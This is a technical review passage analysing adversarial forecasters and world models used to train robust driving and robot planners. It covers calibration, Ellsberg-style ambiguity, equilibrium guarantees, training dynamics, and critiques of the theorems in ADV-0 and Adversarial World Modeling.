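A forecaster is calibrated if events to which it gives a probability of 0.2 happen about one time in five. An adversarial forecaster that gives 0.2 to a swerve that happens one time in a hundred is miscalibrated by design. Hansen and Sargent propose a related check, the detection error probability, which is how often a statistical test would confuse the distorted model with the trusted one. With ten recorded scenes, the best test for distinguishing a swerve rate of 0.01 from one of 0.2 errs about one time in ten. With a hundred scenes, it errs less than one time in five thousand, so a modest amount of data would be enough to reject the forecast of 0.2 as a claim about cyclists.

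Ellsberg's reply to this kind of complaint is that a cautious person "does not actually expect the worst". In Ellsberg's model, the person keeps a best estimate and scores each action by

*ρ* × (expected value under the best estimate) + (1 − *ρ*) × (lowest expected value over the reasonable distributions),

where *ρ* is confidence in the estimate. The caution is in the scoring, and the estimate remains available for other purposes. Kedia and colleagues' training has no such separation, because it overwrites the maximum-likelihood forecaster. Engineers who want probabilities for anything else, such as estimating how often the car will brake, should keep a copy of the original.

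Ellsberg also imagines a critic who asks why anyone would count the bad possibilities twice, since the best estimate already includes them. The answer is that the estimate may rest on very little evidence. This is a good reason for caution on an unfamiliar road, but a weak one after data on thousands of cyclists has been recorded. In Ellsberg's model, caution fades as evidence accumulates. If a win is worth 6, raising *ρ* from 1/4 to 3/4 raises the value of the bet on black from 0.5 to 1.5, closer to the 2 that red is worth. Risk aversion doesn't fade this way, because a collision is just as bad when its probability is well known.

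This offers a way to tell risk aversion from doubt about the estimate. Kedia and colleagues weight the average log-likelihood by a fixed multiplier, so more recordings of the same kind don't change the penalty. For hazards in the data, the resulting caution behaves like risk aversion. Caution about unrecorded hazards fits neither motive, because a risk-averse planner would ignore them and doubt about the estimate should shrink as recordings without swerves accumulate. Forecasts of these hazards make more sense as practice cases for the planner than as beliefs about cyclists.

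### A worst case that depends on the plan

The worst case depends on the bet, so anyone who calls it a belief has to say which worst case they mean. If Ellsberg's person has a *ρ* of 1/4 and a best estimate of one third for each colour, the scoring rule gives black a weight of 1/12 when the bet is on black and 7/12 when the bet is on red or yellow. The same dependence arises in robust reinforcement learning, where a change of policy can also change the worst-case model (Hafsi, Mekkaoui and colleagues, 2026, *Policy Gradient Learning for Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes under Wasserstein Ambiguity*).

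In the cyclist game at a temperature of 2, the car chooses to nudge, and the adversary then forecasts a swerve with probability 0.11. At that probability, holding has an expected cost of 1.1 and nudging has an expected cost of 1.55, so the forecast does not justify the car's plan.

Wald's theory contains a partial reply. Under fairly weak conditions, a minimax rule is also the best rule against one particular distribution, which Wald calls least favourable. The minimax rule may be randomised, as it is in the cyclist game. If the car holds its lane with probability 0.28 and nudges otherwise, the adversary's best forecast is 0.2. Both plans have the same expected cost under that forecast, so no other rule does better against it than the car's.

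An adversarial forecast is still an odd sort of belief, because it can change when only the penalties change. If engineers double the penalty for hitting the cyclist while holding the lane, from 10 to 20, the car nudges every time and the least favourable forecast drops from 0.20 to 0.11, although nothing about the cyclist has changed. Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009), in *The ambiguity aversion literature*, argue more generally that the "beliefs" in such theories have little to do with what economists and game theorists mean by the word.

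### Changing plans and refusing information

Al-Najjar and Weinstein also object that if Ellsberg's choices are rational, so are habits that most economists would call absurd, including sensitivity to irrelevant sunk costs and aversion to information.

The urn shows how the aversion to information can arise. Someone who judges every bet by its lowest chance of winning prefers black or yellow (2/3) to red or yellow (1/3). Before the bet is settled, a friend offers to reveal whether the ball is yellow. If it is, both bets win. If it isn't, the ball is one of 30 red and up to 60 black ones, so the chance of red is at least 1/3, while the chance of black could be zero. The person would then switch to red. Accepting the offer therefore amounts to choosing red or yellow, the bet they first ranked lower, so they would pay the friend not to tell them. A robot that replans several times a second could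 similarly abandon plans for reasons it might have foreseen.

One remedy is to let the adversary choose independently at every step. Hafsi and colleagues call such sets rectangular. A planner can then work backwards from the last step, and its later choices agree with its original plan, but it becomes more pessimistic. In the urn, the adversary could first decide that no ball is yellow and then, separately, that every remaining ball is red, even though the person knows that only 30 are. The lowest chance of winning a bet on black or yellow is then zero, so the person picks red or yellow from the start and never switches.

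The penalty version avoids these problems more simply. Minimising the average of e^(*c*/*τ*) is ordinary expected-utility reasoning with a single trusted forecast, so free information never makes the planner's expected score worse. Costs already incurred multiply every plan's score by the same factor, so they don't affect which plan it chooses. But this planner would not make Ellsberg's choices, because if its forecast gives each colour a probability of one third, it scores red and black equally. Engineers who want the planner to treat unknown odds differently from known ones need something else, such as a set of forecasts.

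### What scoring against a demonstrator changes

A relative payoff repairs some violations of the sure-thing principle. Suppose a branch might fall on the road and add the same loss to every plan, and the forecaster may give the swerve and the branch a combined probability of up to 0.3. If the branch adds no loss, the worst-case expected loss is 3 for holding the lane and 2.5 for nudging, so the car nudges. If the branch adds a loss of 20, the forecaster puts all 0.3 on the branch. The expected loss is then 6 for holding and 6.7 for nudging, so the car holds its lane. A hazard that no plan can avoid therefore makes the car less careful around the cyclist. If the payoff is instead measured relative to a demonstrator who nudges and would also be hit, the branch scores zero, and the car nudges in both cases.

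Ellsberg notes that people who choose by regret, their shortfall from the best available action, can't violate the sure-thing principle but give up a complete ordering of actions. Subtracting one fixed demonstrator's cost keeps the ordering complete but only partly prevents violations of the sure-thing principle, because the cost of the branch still affects the comparison if the demonstrator would have avoided it.

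The results for information are similar. If the demonstrator bets on black or yellow, copying that bet is best both before and after the friend speaks, so the reversal disappears. If the demonstrator declines to bet, there is nothing to subtract, and the reversal returns in full.

Relative scoring doesn't make the forecast calibrated, since only forecasts of at least 0.2 explain the nudge. It can also make the forecast depend more on the plan. With the KL penalty at a temperature of 0.9, the forecaster gives a 0.72 probability of veering if the car holds its lane. If the car nudges, as the demonstrator did, the forecaster has nothing to gain and its forecast returns to 0.01, which makes holding the lane the better plan again.

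## Which equilibria exist and what they guarantee

The planner and the forecaster are not in equilibrium if each keeps changing its choice in response to the other. Whether an equilibrium exists depends on the choices available to both players and on what the planner knows when it chooses. Three of the driving and imitation papers also prove that a planner at or near equilibrium will perform well, but real training only partly meets the assumptions behind these proofs.

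### Exact, approximate and local equilibria

Let *p* be the planner's strategy, a probability distribution over plans, and let *f* be the forecaster's, a distribution over other people's motions. *U*(*p*, *f*) is the expected relative payoff, which the planner minimises. A pair (*p\**, *f\**) is an exact equilibrium if

*U*(*p\**, *f*) ≤ *U*(*p\**, *f\**) ≤ *U*(*p*, *f\**)

for every alternative *p* and *f*. In an approximate equilibrium with error *ε*, a player might gain by switching, but never by more than *ε*. Suppose the car nudges and the forecast probability of veering is 0.19. The planner could gain 0.05 by holding its lane and the forecaster could gain nothing, so *ε* is 0.05.

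Both definitions are global, because they compare each strategy with every alternative. A local equilibrium only has to hold against small changes in strategy. For example, a robot might be squeezing between a wall and a pedestrian whom the forecaster has moved as close as its limit allows. A small step either way makes the robot's position worse, so this is a local equilibrium. It isn't a global one if the robot could pass safely on the pedestrian's other side.

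John von Neumann proved in 1928 that every zero-sum game with finitely many choices has a global equilibrium if both players may randomise. In the cyclist example, suppose the forecaster must predict one motion with certainty. The planner answers "stays" by holding its lane, for a relative payoff of −1, and "veers" by staying behind, for −2. The forecaster can therefore secure only −1 by moving first, while the planner can secure only 0, by nudging. Because these values differ, no pair of choices is stable. If the forecaster can randomise, predicting "veers" with any probability from 0.2 to 0.6 raises the value it can secure to 0, which matches the planner's.

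### Why two learners reach an equilibrium on average

Kedia and colleagues rely on a standard argument about no-regret learning, which they cite without spelling out. Suppose the players have met for *N* rounds, using strategies *pᵢ* and *fᵢ* in round *i*, and let *A* be the average payoff. The planner's regret is how much lower the average would have been under the best single strategy in hindsight:

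*R*ₚ = *A* − min over *p* of (1/*N*) Σ *U*(*p*, *fᵢ*).

The forecaster's regret is how much higher it could have pushed the average:

*R*_f = max over *f* of (1/*N*) Σ *U*(*pᵢ*, *f*) − *A*.

Now let *p̄* and *f̄* be the averages of the strategies over all the rounds. Expected cost is linear in each player's probabilities, so averaging the payoffs against *f*₁, *f*₂ and so on gives the same number as playing once against *f̄*. The two definitions become

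*A* = min over *p* of *U*(*p*, *f̄*) + *R*ₚ,

*A* = max over *f* of *U*(*p̄*, *f*) − *R*_f.

Setting them equal gives

max over *f* of *U*(*p̄*, *f*) − min over *p* of *U*(*p*, *f̄*) = *R*ₚ + *R*_f.

The payoff *U*(*p̄*, *f̄*) lies between the two terms on the left, so neither player can gain more than *R*ₚ + *R*_f by switching away from the average pair. If both regrets shrink towards zero, the average pair approaches an equilibrium. For common methods, regret shrinks in proportion to 1/√*N*, so reducing the error tenfold takes a hundred times as many rounds.

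The likelihood penalty makes the forecaster's objective concave instead of linear. This turns some of the equalities into inequalities, but the argument still holds because they go in the right direction.

The guarantee applies to the average strategies *p̄* and *f̄*, not to the strategies in the last round. In the corridor where a pedestrian picks a side, a planner that alternates between left and right has an average strategy that picks each side with equal probability, even though the planner picks only one side in each round. To use *p̄*, engineers would store the planner from every round and pick one at random for each scene. Swamy and colleagues note that such a mixture can also be converted into a single randomised policy. Averaging the paths themselves would be a mistake, because the path halfway between left and right leads into the pedestrian. Kedia and colleagues' algorithm returns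 the latest planner and forecaster, which the guarantee does not cover.

### Probabilities are not weights

The payoff is linear in each player's distribution, as Kedia and colleagues say, but not in the neural network weights that their algorithm adjusts. For example, a forecaster might have one weight, *w*, that sets the probability of veering to 1/(1 + e^(−*w*)). Weights of −4 and 0 give probabilities of 0.02 and 0.50, which average 0.26, but the average weight, −2, gives 0.12. Holding the lane scores about 0.3 worse than the demonstrator when the probability is 0.26 and 0.4 better when it is 0.12, so averaging the weights instead of the probabilities changes which driver scores better.

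Gradient descent has a no-regret guarantee when the loss is convex in the parameters being adjusted. The loss is generally not convex in a network's weights, so the argument's no-regret premise and its averaging step both fail.

Agarwal and colleagues, whose adversary tampers with the forecaster's input, claim less. Because their cost function is not convex, they look only for a local equilibrium in the weights. They cite earlier work showing that ordinary gradient methods may not reach a local equilibrium in a zero-sum game. They also cite a more elaborate update that reaches one if it exists, but it was too slow for their networks, so they used a standard optimiser and then checked the result.

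The check of slope and curvature that the paper calls "sufficient" is only necessary, because it allows zero curvature. For example, if the cost is *f*³ − *a*², where *f* is the forecaster's weight and *a* is the adversary's, the point *f* = *a* = 0 passes the check, but the forecaster can still lower the cost by making *f* slightly negative. The check becomes sufficient if it requires the cost to curve strictly upwards in every direction for the forecaster and strictly downwards in every direction for the adversary.

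Their networks can't pass the strict test in practice. Each hidden unit outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise, so doubling the weights going into a unit and halving those going out leaves the network's output unchanged, and the cost function is flat along that direction. This flatness is harmless, and strict curvature in all the other directions would be enough, but anyone checking for it has to separate the harmless flat directions from the rest.

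Even a genuine local equilibrium guarantees little robustness, only that a slightly different adversary would do no more damage. Agarwal and colleagues observe that this guarantee would extend to every adversary if the cost were concave in the adversary's weights, but the cost is not concave in their examples.

### What the planner knows when it chooses

Hedging only makes sense for a planner that doesn't know what is coming. Suppose cyclists really do veer with probability 0.3, and compare three planners under the original costs:

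| What the planner has | What it does | Real expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| The cyclist's actual choice, in advance | Holds the lane or stays behind | 1.2 |
| Only the probability, 0.3 | Nudges | 2.5 |
| One motion drawn from the forecast, which it takes as certain | Holds the lane 70% of the time, stays behind 30% | 3.3 |

The last planner acts as if it were the first. As in the corridor, the game scores it against the same sample it saw, so its cost in training is only 1.2. On the road its cost is 3.3, which is worse than nudging every time. The forecast was perfectly calibrated, so the whole loss comes from treating a sample as a fact.

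Kedia and colleagues' equations describe this last kind of planner, which never nudges. The payoff is still linear in the forecast and in the planner's response to each motion, so the no-regret argument still applies. But it leads to the careless equilibrium, in which the forecaster predicts no swerve and the car holds its lane.

Their training loop differs from that game because it holds the plan fixed while updating the forecaster and, in the street experiments, uses a single forecast path. If such a loop converges, the path must be the most damaging response to the plan, after accounting for the penalty, and the plan must be the best response to the path. This is an equilibrium of the game in which the planner doesn't see the forecast, since the planner can anticipate a fixed path without seeing it. But neither player randomises in this equilibrium, and the cyclist game with two possible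 motions has no equilibrium of that kind.

Real paths vary continuously, so a milder kind of caution is possible. Suppose an accurate forecast puts the cyclist 1.5 metres from the car and the cost function has a safety margin of one metre. The car doesn't need to move. If the adversarial forecaster shifts the cyclist's predicted path one metre closer, the gap falls to half a metre, and the car moves over by half a metre to restore the margin. It would have done the same with an accurate forecast and a two-metre margin.

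A single-path adversary therefore works much like an extra safety margin that varies with the scene. The planner avoids one displaced path rather than weighing a likely future against an unlikely one, so this source of caution would disappear if the forecaster moved the path back. The planner also learns caution by imitating careful demonstrators. There may be a third source if the network partly ignores the forecast and relies on the context, because it must then choose a plan that works against several forecasts. Engineers could look for this third source by giving the trained planner a harmless forecast in a risky scene and checking whether it still leaves room.

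Kedia and colleagues plan to extend the method to forecasts with several distinct futures. This would restore hedging only if the planner had to choose one plan for all of them. Giving the planner one future at a time would recreate the case in the third row of the table.

### From an equilibrium to the imitation gap

Swamy and colleagues prove what an approximate equilibrium is worth in imitation learning. A run lasts *T* steps, with a reward between −1 and 1 at each step. The adversary scores the learner against the expert with functions half as large as the possible rewards, averaged over the steps. Copying the expert would score zero against any of these functions, so at an approximate equilibrium with error *ε* none of them can score the learner more than *ε* worse. The true reward is twice one of these functions. Multiplying by two and by the number of steps gives

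expert's total reward − learner's total reward ≤ 2*Tε*.

With 100 steps and an error of 0.01, the learner loses at most 2 points out of a possible 200.

This version requires running the learner in its environment. Another version uses only the situations that the expert visited, and compares the total future reward that follows each action. Those totals can be *T* times as large as a single reward, so the bound becomes 2*T*²*ε*. In the same example the bound is 200, the largest loss possible, so it guarantees nothing. Swamy and colleagues show that losses do grow with *T*² in some problems, because one mistake can take the learner somewhere the expert never went, where it keeps making mistakes. If the expert can say what it would do in the learner's situations, the bound improves to the order of *εHT*, where *H* measures how much reward a single mistake loses if the expert then takes over.

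Kedia and colleagues state that an equilibrium with error *ε* in their game also limits the imitation gap to *ε*. The relative payoff against the observed distribution is indeed at most *ε*, because the value of the game is at most zero and the ball always contains that distribution. But they then treat this payoff as the imitation gap, which fails in the corridor, where the payoff was zero and the gap was 0.5. The stated bound holds only if the demonstrator and the other people move independently given the context, and the planner doesn't treat a sampled future as the actual one.

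Even then, the guarantee covers only one plan made from a recorded situation. A robot that replans as it goes soon reaches situations created by its own earlier plans. The recordings may not contain these situations, which is the problem behind the *T*² bound.

### What ADV-0's theorems establish

*Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* proves a convergence theorem for ADV-0, in which an attacker picks another vehicle's trajectory. The proof starts with arbitrary guesses at the total reward the car can still expect from each traffic situation. An update recalculates these guesses, assuming the car takes its best action and the attacker chooses the worst traffic, with a KL penalty for unusual behaviour. Rewards one step later count *γ* times as much, where *γ* is below 1. If two sets of guesses differ by at most *D*, the updated sets differ by at most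 *γD*, so repeating the update converges to the same answer from any starting guesses. At the paper's *γ* of 0.99, about 460 updates shrink any initial difference a hundredfold.

That much is sound, but the theorem describes the answer as a Nash equilibrium, which means an exact equilibrium. The update lets the attacker respond after the car has picked a single action, and the resulting pair need not be stable. The cyclist game at a temperature of 2 is a one-step counterexample. The car nudges, but once the attacker has responded, holding the lane would give the car a lower score. At the true equilibrium the car chooses randomly between the two plans, which lowers its worst-case score from 1.21 to 1.14. The theorem can be repaired by letting the car randomise and making the attacker commit before the car's action is drawn. The paper's appendix cites the minimax result needed for this repair,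 but then calculates the attacker's response to each action separately.

The theorem also assumes that both players optimise exactly, and that the attacker makes a new choice and incurs the penalty at every step. ADV-0 instead uses gradient updates and a finite set of candidates, and its attacker commits to one trajectory per scene, so the appendix describes the theorem as a result about an idealised game.

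A further theorem concerns real traffic. Let *J* be the car's expected return and *V* the largest return possible in absolute value. Then

*J*(real) ≥ *J*(attacked) − [√2 *γ*/(1 − *γ*)] *V* √KL,

where KL is the attacker's average divergence from the pretrained traffic model. At *γ* = 0.99, the factor in square brackets is 140. Returns can differ by at most 2*V*, so the bound is empty unless the divergence is below about 0.0002 nats. The car needed an adversary 0.43 nats from the data before it would nudge away from the cyclist, and at that distance the theorem subtracts 92 times the largest possible return. A companion theorem, called a "worst-case safety certificate", limits safety costs in the same way and needs an even smaller divergence, about 0.00005.

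Most of this looseness is avoidable. The proof allows the traffic to differ from the model in a new way at every step, but the attacker chooses only once per scene. With one choice, the return is an average over a single draw, and the penalty is only √2 *V* √KL, which is 99 times smaller. At 0.43 nats the penalty is 0.93*V*, which is still large but no longer makes the bound vacuous.

The proof assumes that real traffic matches the pretrained model. If it did, engineers could train the car on the model directly, and the right-hand side of the bound would be highest with no attacker. The theorem therefore can't explain why adversarial training should help. The paper adds that real traffic may be any distribution within a set distance of the model, but that claim needs another penalty for the distance between the two.

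A more direct argument does give the attacker a purpose. Suppose its attack comes within *e* of the worst possible score, counting both the car's return and the KL penalty at temperature *τ*. Real traffic is one of the options it could have chosen, so

*J*(real) ≥ *J*(attacked) − *e* − *τ* KL(real ‖ model).

If the temperature is 0.1, measured in the car's points, each nat of divergence weakens the guarantee by only 0.1 points. The guarantee then depends almost entirely on *e*, how far the attacker falls short of the worst case. ADV-0's shortcut for scoring attacks adds roughly 2.3 points to *e*, judging by the comparison with full simulation. The attacks missing from the 32 candidates add an unknown amount.

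### Guarantees near a reference planner

*World Models as Adversaries* doesn't claim to solve its full game. Adversarial World Modeling trains the attackers against a fixed reference planner, freezes them, and then trains a new planner that has to stay close to the reference. The theory bounds how far this shortcut can leave the new planner's worst-case utility below that of the best planner within the permitted distance. The shortfall is at most the sum of four terms:

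- the attackers' training error against the reference planner
- the new planner's training error against the frozen attackers
- the harm from attacks that the system cannot generate
- a term that grows with the permitted distance from the reference planner.

The last term appears because attacks designed for one planner may not be the worst for another. If two planners' action probabilities differ by at most *d* in total variation at every step, the chance that their runs have diverged by step *t* is at most *td*. With no discounting and a utility between −*u* and *u* at each step, their expected total utilities over *H* steps therefore differ by at most *uH*(*H* + 1)*d*. The bound uses this inequality twice.

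For ten steps and *u* = 1, the term is 220*d*, while total utilities can differ by at most 20, so the guarantee is uninformative once *d* exceeds about 0.09. For it to remain informative, a reference planner that almost always holds its lane would have to keep doing so about nine times in ten. Even if the theorem is true and the new planner is close to the best available, every available planner might be reckless.

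The harm from missing attacks can't be measured either, because that would require knowing the true worst attack. The paper also gives a bound that is easier to use: performance in normal traffic falls by no more than an allowed margin plus an amount calculated from the training penalty, which engineers can observe. This bound doesn't cover safety under attack, and according to the paper, the method has no formal closed-loop safety guarantee.

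### When real behaviour lies outside the ball

A guarantee that holds for every distribution in a ball does not cover distributions outside it. Suppose the limit allows veering probabilities up to 0.1 and the demonstrator nudges. The planner holds its lane and is guaranteed to beat the demonstrator by at least 0.5 on average anywhere in the ball. On a road full of potholes, where half the cyclists veer, the same plan does 1.5 worse than the demonstrator on average. Training does not reveal this failure, because the planner reached an exact equilibrium of the game it was given.

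A penalty degrades more gradually than a fixed ball. At an approximate equilibrium of Kedia and colleagues' penalised game, the planner's relative payoff against any real distribution is at most

*ε* + *λ* KL(observed ‖ real).

With *λ* = 8, if people on a new street do something absent from the recordings 20 per cent of the time and otherwise behave as they did in the recordings, the divergence is 0.22 nats and the planner does worse than the demonstrator by at most 1.8 + *ε*. The bound therefore covers unrecorded hazards, but if people on the new street never do something that was common in the recordings, the divergence is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing. The bound also requires a global equilibrium, which gradient training of networks doesn't guarantee.

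The planner can cause people to behave in ways that fall outside the ball. The recordings show how people moved around the demonstrator, and they may react differently to a robot that moves differently. If pedestrians learn that the robot always gives way, more of them will step in front of it. A larger radius helps only if the larger ball includes the new behaviour, so engineers would need new recordings of people around the new planner.

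## How training behaves

A game can have an equilibrium that training never reaches. Suppose the planner picks a number *x* to minimise the payoff *x* × *y*, and the forecaster picks *y* to maximise it. The only equilibrium is *x* = *y* = 0, because if either number is nonzero, the other player can improve its result without limit.

The corridor, where a pedestrian takes one side and the robot should take the other, is a game of this kind. If the planner goes left with probability ½ + *x* and the forecast puts the pedestrian on the left with probability ½ + *y*, the two collide with probability ½ + 2*xy*. The recorded demonstrator went each way equally often and so collides with probability ½ under any forecast, which makes the relative payoff 2*xy*.

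### Circles and spirals

Gradient training moves each number a little in the direction that helps the player who controls it. The slope of *xy* is *y* in the *x* direction and *x* in the *y* direction. With steps of size 0.1, a round in which both players move at once is therefore

*x* → *x* − 0.1*y* and *y* → *y* + 0.1*x*.

Squaring the new values and adding them gives 1.01(*x*² + *y*²), so the pair ends every round about half a per cent further from the equilibrium. Over 100 rounds, it circles the equilibrium roughly one and a half times and finishes 1.64 times as far away as it started. Each player makes the right move against the other's old position, but the other moves at the same time. Smaller steps slow the drift but don't stop it. With steps of 0.01, the same number of circuits takes 1,000 rounds and increases the distance by 5 per cent.

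If the players take turns, so that the forecaster responds to the planner's latest move, the quantity *x*² + *y*² − 0.1*xy* stays exactly the same from round to round. The point (*x*, *y*) therefore moves around a slightly flattened circle forever.

The average of all the pairs so far is closer to the equilibrium than the last pair. After 100 simultaneous rounds starting from *x* = 1 and *y* = 0, the last pair is 1.64 from the equilibrium and the average is 0.26 from it. When the players take turns, the average is 0.19 away after 100 rounds and at most about 0.02 away after 1,000, although the last pair is still circling at a distance of about 1. With simultaneous steps of a fixed size, the average also moves away from the equilibrium eventually, because the spiral keeps growing. The usual no-regret guarantee for gradient steps therefore requires bounded strategies, and smaller steps for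 longer games. In the corridor, the probabilities must stay between 0 and 1, so the spiral runs into those limits and the planner swings between always going left and always going right.

Kedia and colleagues' algorithm trains each player on the other's stored output, so both effectively move at once. It returns the last pair of players. In the corridor without a likelihood penalty, the returned robot would favour one side, and which side would depend on when training stopped.

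The likelihood penalty can prevent this outward spiral. In the corridor, a penalty with multiplier *λ* pulls the forecast back towards the recorded half-and-half split, with a force of about 4*λy* near the equilibrium. For small enough steps, the pair then moves inwards whenever *λ* is larger than the step size. With *λ* = 0.2 and steps of 0.05, it covers roughly four fifths of the distance to the equilibrium in 100 rounds. Without the penalty, it would spiral outwards with the same steps. The multiplier therefore damps the cycling as well as keeping forecasts plausible. However, this calculation applies to probabilities near an equilibrium, and a neural network's weights may behave differently.

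Another remedy, the extragradient method, needs no penalty. G. M. Korpelevich published it in 1976. Both players take a trial step, measure the slopes there, and then use those slopes to step from their original position, so each round needs twice as many gradient calculations. In the *xy* game, 100 rounds with steps of 0.1 reduce the distance from the equilibrium to 0.61 of its starting value. For smooth payoffs that are convex in *x* and concave in *y*, mathematicians have proved that the last pair converges, although in the worst case its error falls only in proportion to 1/√*N* over *N* rounds, compared with 1/*N* for the average. These proofs don't cover games between neural networks, whose payoffs lack the required shape, and *World Models as Adversaries* contains no convergence proof for updating both networks together.

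### Runaway pessimism

Training can collapse altogether in Rigter and colleagues' game, where a learned model of the world is trained to lower the robot's expected reward while still fitting the data. This is worse than cycling, which leaves the players near where they began. Qiao and colleagues found that results were sensitive to the adversarial weight on a running task, and they saw the same sensitivity across the nine datasets they tested. Weights of 0, 0.0003 (the published setting) and 0.005 produced almost the same scores and value estimates, which suggests that the adversary had very little effect at these settings. At 0.05 and 0.1, the value estimates diverged and performance collapsed. The gradient of the adversarial term exploded on two of the nine datasets at 0.05 and on seven at 0.1.

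The finding that small weights have little effect is hard to reconcile with Rigter and colleagues' comparison, in which the adversarial term helped on average. The two teams used different code and different sets of datasets. Qiao and colleagues also tested no weights between 0.005 and 0.05, so a weight in that range might be useful without causing a collapse. Anyone looking for it would have to search separately for each task, and runs with too high a weight would probably fail.

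Qiao and colleagues trace the collapse to how the adversary learns. It follows the gradient of the value estimate, which leads it towards regions where value drops sharply. The estimate is learned partly from the model's predictions, so worse predictions lower it further. The likelihood term counteracts this only where there are recordings. Small distortions also add up over a long run. If each later reward counts 0.99 times as much as the one before, a loss of 1 point at every step lowers the total value by 100.

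Their alternative, ROMI, trains the model to bring the value of its predictions towards a target instead of making that value as low as possible. The target is the lowest value among ten states sampled near the recorded next state. Once the predictions reach the target, training no longer pushes their value lower.

A physically wrong prediction can still have the right value, so matching values isn't enough to train the model. ROMI adds a second network that gives each recorded transition a weight between 0.5 and 2. The model trains on the weighted recordings by maximum likelihood, and the weighting network learns which weights bring the model's predicted values closest to the pessimistic target. When Qiao and colleagues removed the weighting and trained the model on the target alone, its prediction errors grew and the robots performed worse on both datasets tested.

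The limits on the weights also restrict how pessimistic the model can become. Take a cyclist who veers in one of every hundred recorded scenes. If every veering scene has a weight of 2, every other scene has a weight of 0.5, and the model fits the weighted recordings exactly, the probability of veering becomes

0.02 / (0.02 + 0.495) = 0.039.

That is nearly four times the recorded rate, but far below the 0.2 at which the car in the cyclist example starts to nudge. A design that keeps training stable can therefore rule out the forecasts a planner needs to learn to guard against rare hazards.

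ROMI scored a total of 953.5 on twelve datasets, against 804.1 for Rigter and colleagues' method in the same code. Training took about a quarter longer per pass. Engineers still have to choose the radius before training, and Qiao and colleagues used radii from 0.01 to 1 for these datasets.

Kedia and colleagues' forecaster is less exposed to this kind of collapse. Its collision cost is a fixed formula, not an estimate that training keeps revising, and moving a person by one metre changes that cost by at most 1 at each moment. ADV-0 also scores attacks with a fixed formula. The danger is greatest when the adversary's reward comes from a learned value that the adversary can also influence.

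### An opponent that moves and one that stands still

Even with a well-behaved reward, a planner can struggle to learn against an adversary that changes all the time. One answer is to train the adversary first and then freeze it. *World Models as Adversaries* compares four schedules, using three runs of each. The table gives computation relative to the adversary-first schedule, and driving scores out of 100 on a set of hard scenes and a set of randomly chosen ones:

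| Schedule | Computation | Runs finished | Hard scenes | Random scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner only, no adversary | 0.62 | 3 of 3 | 77.45 | 90.04 |
| Both players updated in one loop | 2.35 | 2 of 3 | 78.30 | 89.30 |
| Short joint phase, then frozen adversary | 1.45 | 3 of 3 | 79.30 | 90.20 |
| Adversary first, then frozen | 1.00 | 3 of 3 | 80.05 | 90.71 |

Joint training took the most compute of any schedule, and on random scenes it did worse than training with no adversary. The planner also needed 18,500 updates before it stopped improving in the worst fifth of scenes, compared with 9,000 against an adversary trained in advance.

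Three runs per schedule are too few to show how often joint training fails. A method that failed a third of the time would still complete all three runs about 30 per cent of the time. Scores on hard scenes had a standard deviation between runs of 1.65 for joint training and 0.40 for the adversary-first schedule, so the gap of 1.75 points suggests a difference but doesn't establish one. The gap in computation is much larger and harder to attribute to chance.

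The schedule may also matter less than what the planner trains on. In each scene, the frozen adversary can attack with one vehicle or two, and the planner's loss concentrates on the worst quarter of the probability. If the two-vehicle attack has a probability of 0.1 and does more harm relative to the reference planner, it gets a weight of 0.1/0.25 = 0.4. Weighting the attacks by their ordinary probabilities instead lowered the score on hard scenes from 80.05 to 76.80, below that of the planner with no adversary. This 3.25-point drop is nearly twice the difference between joint and adversary-first training.

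Freezing the adversary can leave the planner vulnerable to other adversaries. In the corridor, suppose a reference planner goes left 60 per cent of the time. An adversary trained against it learns to put the pedestrian on the left every time. A second planner trained against that frozen adversary learns to go right every time. Training is stable, but a second adversary could make this planner collide on every run by putting the pedestrian on the right.

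Adversarial World Modeling, the system behind the table, reduces this risk in two ways. Its frozen attackers still react to what the car does during a run, and the new planner has to stay close to the reference planner, so it should have similar weaknesses. But the researchers trained each player for only one round. They could have trained a new adversary against the new planner, frozen it and repeated the process, though this would have taken more computation and might have brought the cycling back.

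### The case for an adversary that keeps learning

*Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* argues against a fixed adversary. As a car learns to handle common attacks, the situations it still fails in become rarer, and a fixed traffic generator will rarely produce them. The paper's method, ADV-0, therefore alternates between updating the car and updating the generator that proposes attacks.

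The generator update turns scores into comparisons. ADV-0 pairs up the candidate attacks it has scored, preferring the trajectory that gives the car the lower return. The system discards a pair if the two scores are too close, since the difference might be noise, or if the trajectories are nearly the same. For a preferred trajectory *w* and a rejected one *l*, the loss is

−ln *σ*(*τ*[*D*(*w*) − *D*(*l*)]),

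where *D* is the logarithm of the trajectory's probability under the current generator divided by its probability under the original traffic model, *τ* is the temperature, and *σ*(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)). Lowering the loss makes damaging trajectories more likely relative to ordinary traffic, and harmless ones less likely.

This is direct preference optimisation, a method researchers developed for language models, where the comparisons are usually between two answers. It is attractive here because it needs neither a gradient through the simulator nor a learned value estimate. The update from each pair also shrinks as the generator comes to favour the preferred trajectory, whereas the update to Rigter and colleagues' adversary grows as the value estimate becomes steeper.

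According to the paper, the update leads to the ideal attacker, which reweights ordinary traffic by the exponential of the harm to the car. The proof assumes that preferences are partly random, so a slightly more damaging trajectory is preferred only slightly more than half the time. The generator can then learn how large the difference in harm is from how often the more damaging trajectory is preferred. ADV-0 instead marks the more damaging trajectory as preferred every time. Once a pair has passed the filter, a difference of 30 points has no more effect than a difference of 2, and the loss keeps falling as the generator's preference becomes more extreme. The formula alone therefore doesn't keep the attacker at the intended distance from ordinary traffic. The limited number of updates and the changes in preferences as the car learns probably help keep it there.

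In the experiments, cars did perform better when trained with generator updates. Across five kinds of test traffic and six learning algorithms, they earned an average return of 46.1, compared with 42.7 for cars trained without the updates. The standard deviation between runs was 1 to 2 points. Updating made the attacker only moderately harder to face, lowering the return by 4.9 per cent for cars trained without the updates and by 2.5 per cent for cars trained with them.

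These results don't contradict the case for freezing. The version of ADV-0 without generator updates still chose among its candidates according to the car's recent runs, so neither attacker in the comparison was completely frozen. The two methods also differ in how much the planner can change. ADV-0's main experiments trained driving policies by reinforcement learning without tying them to a competent reference planner, and such a policy's weaknesses can change a great deal during training. Adversarial World Modeling fine-tuned a competent reference planner and penalised large changes, so an attack that worked on the reference planner is more likely to stay relevant to the new one.

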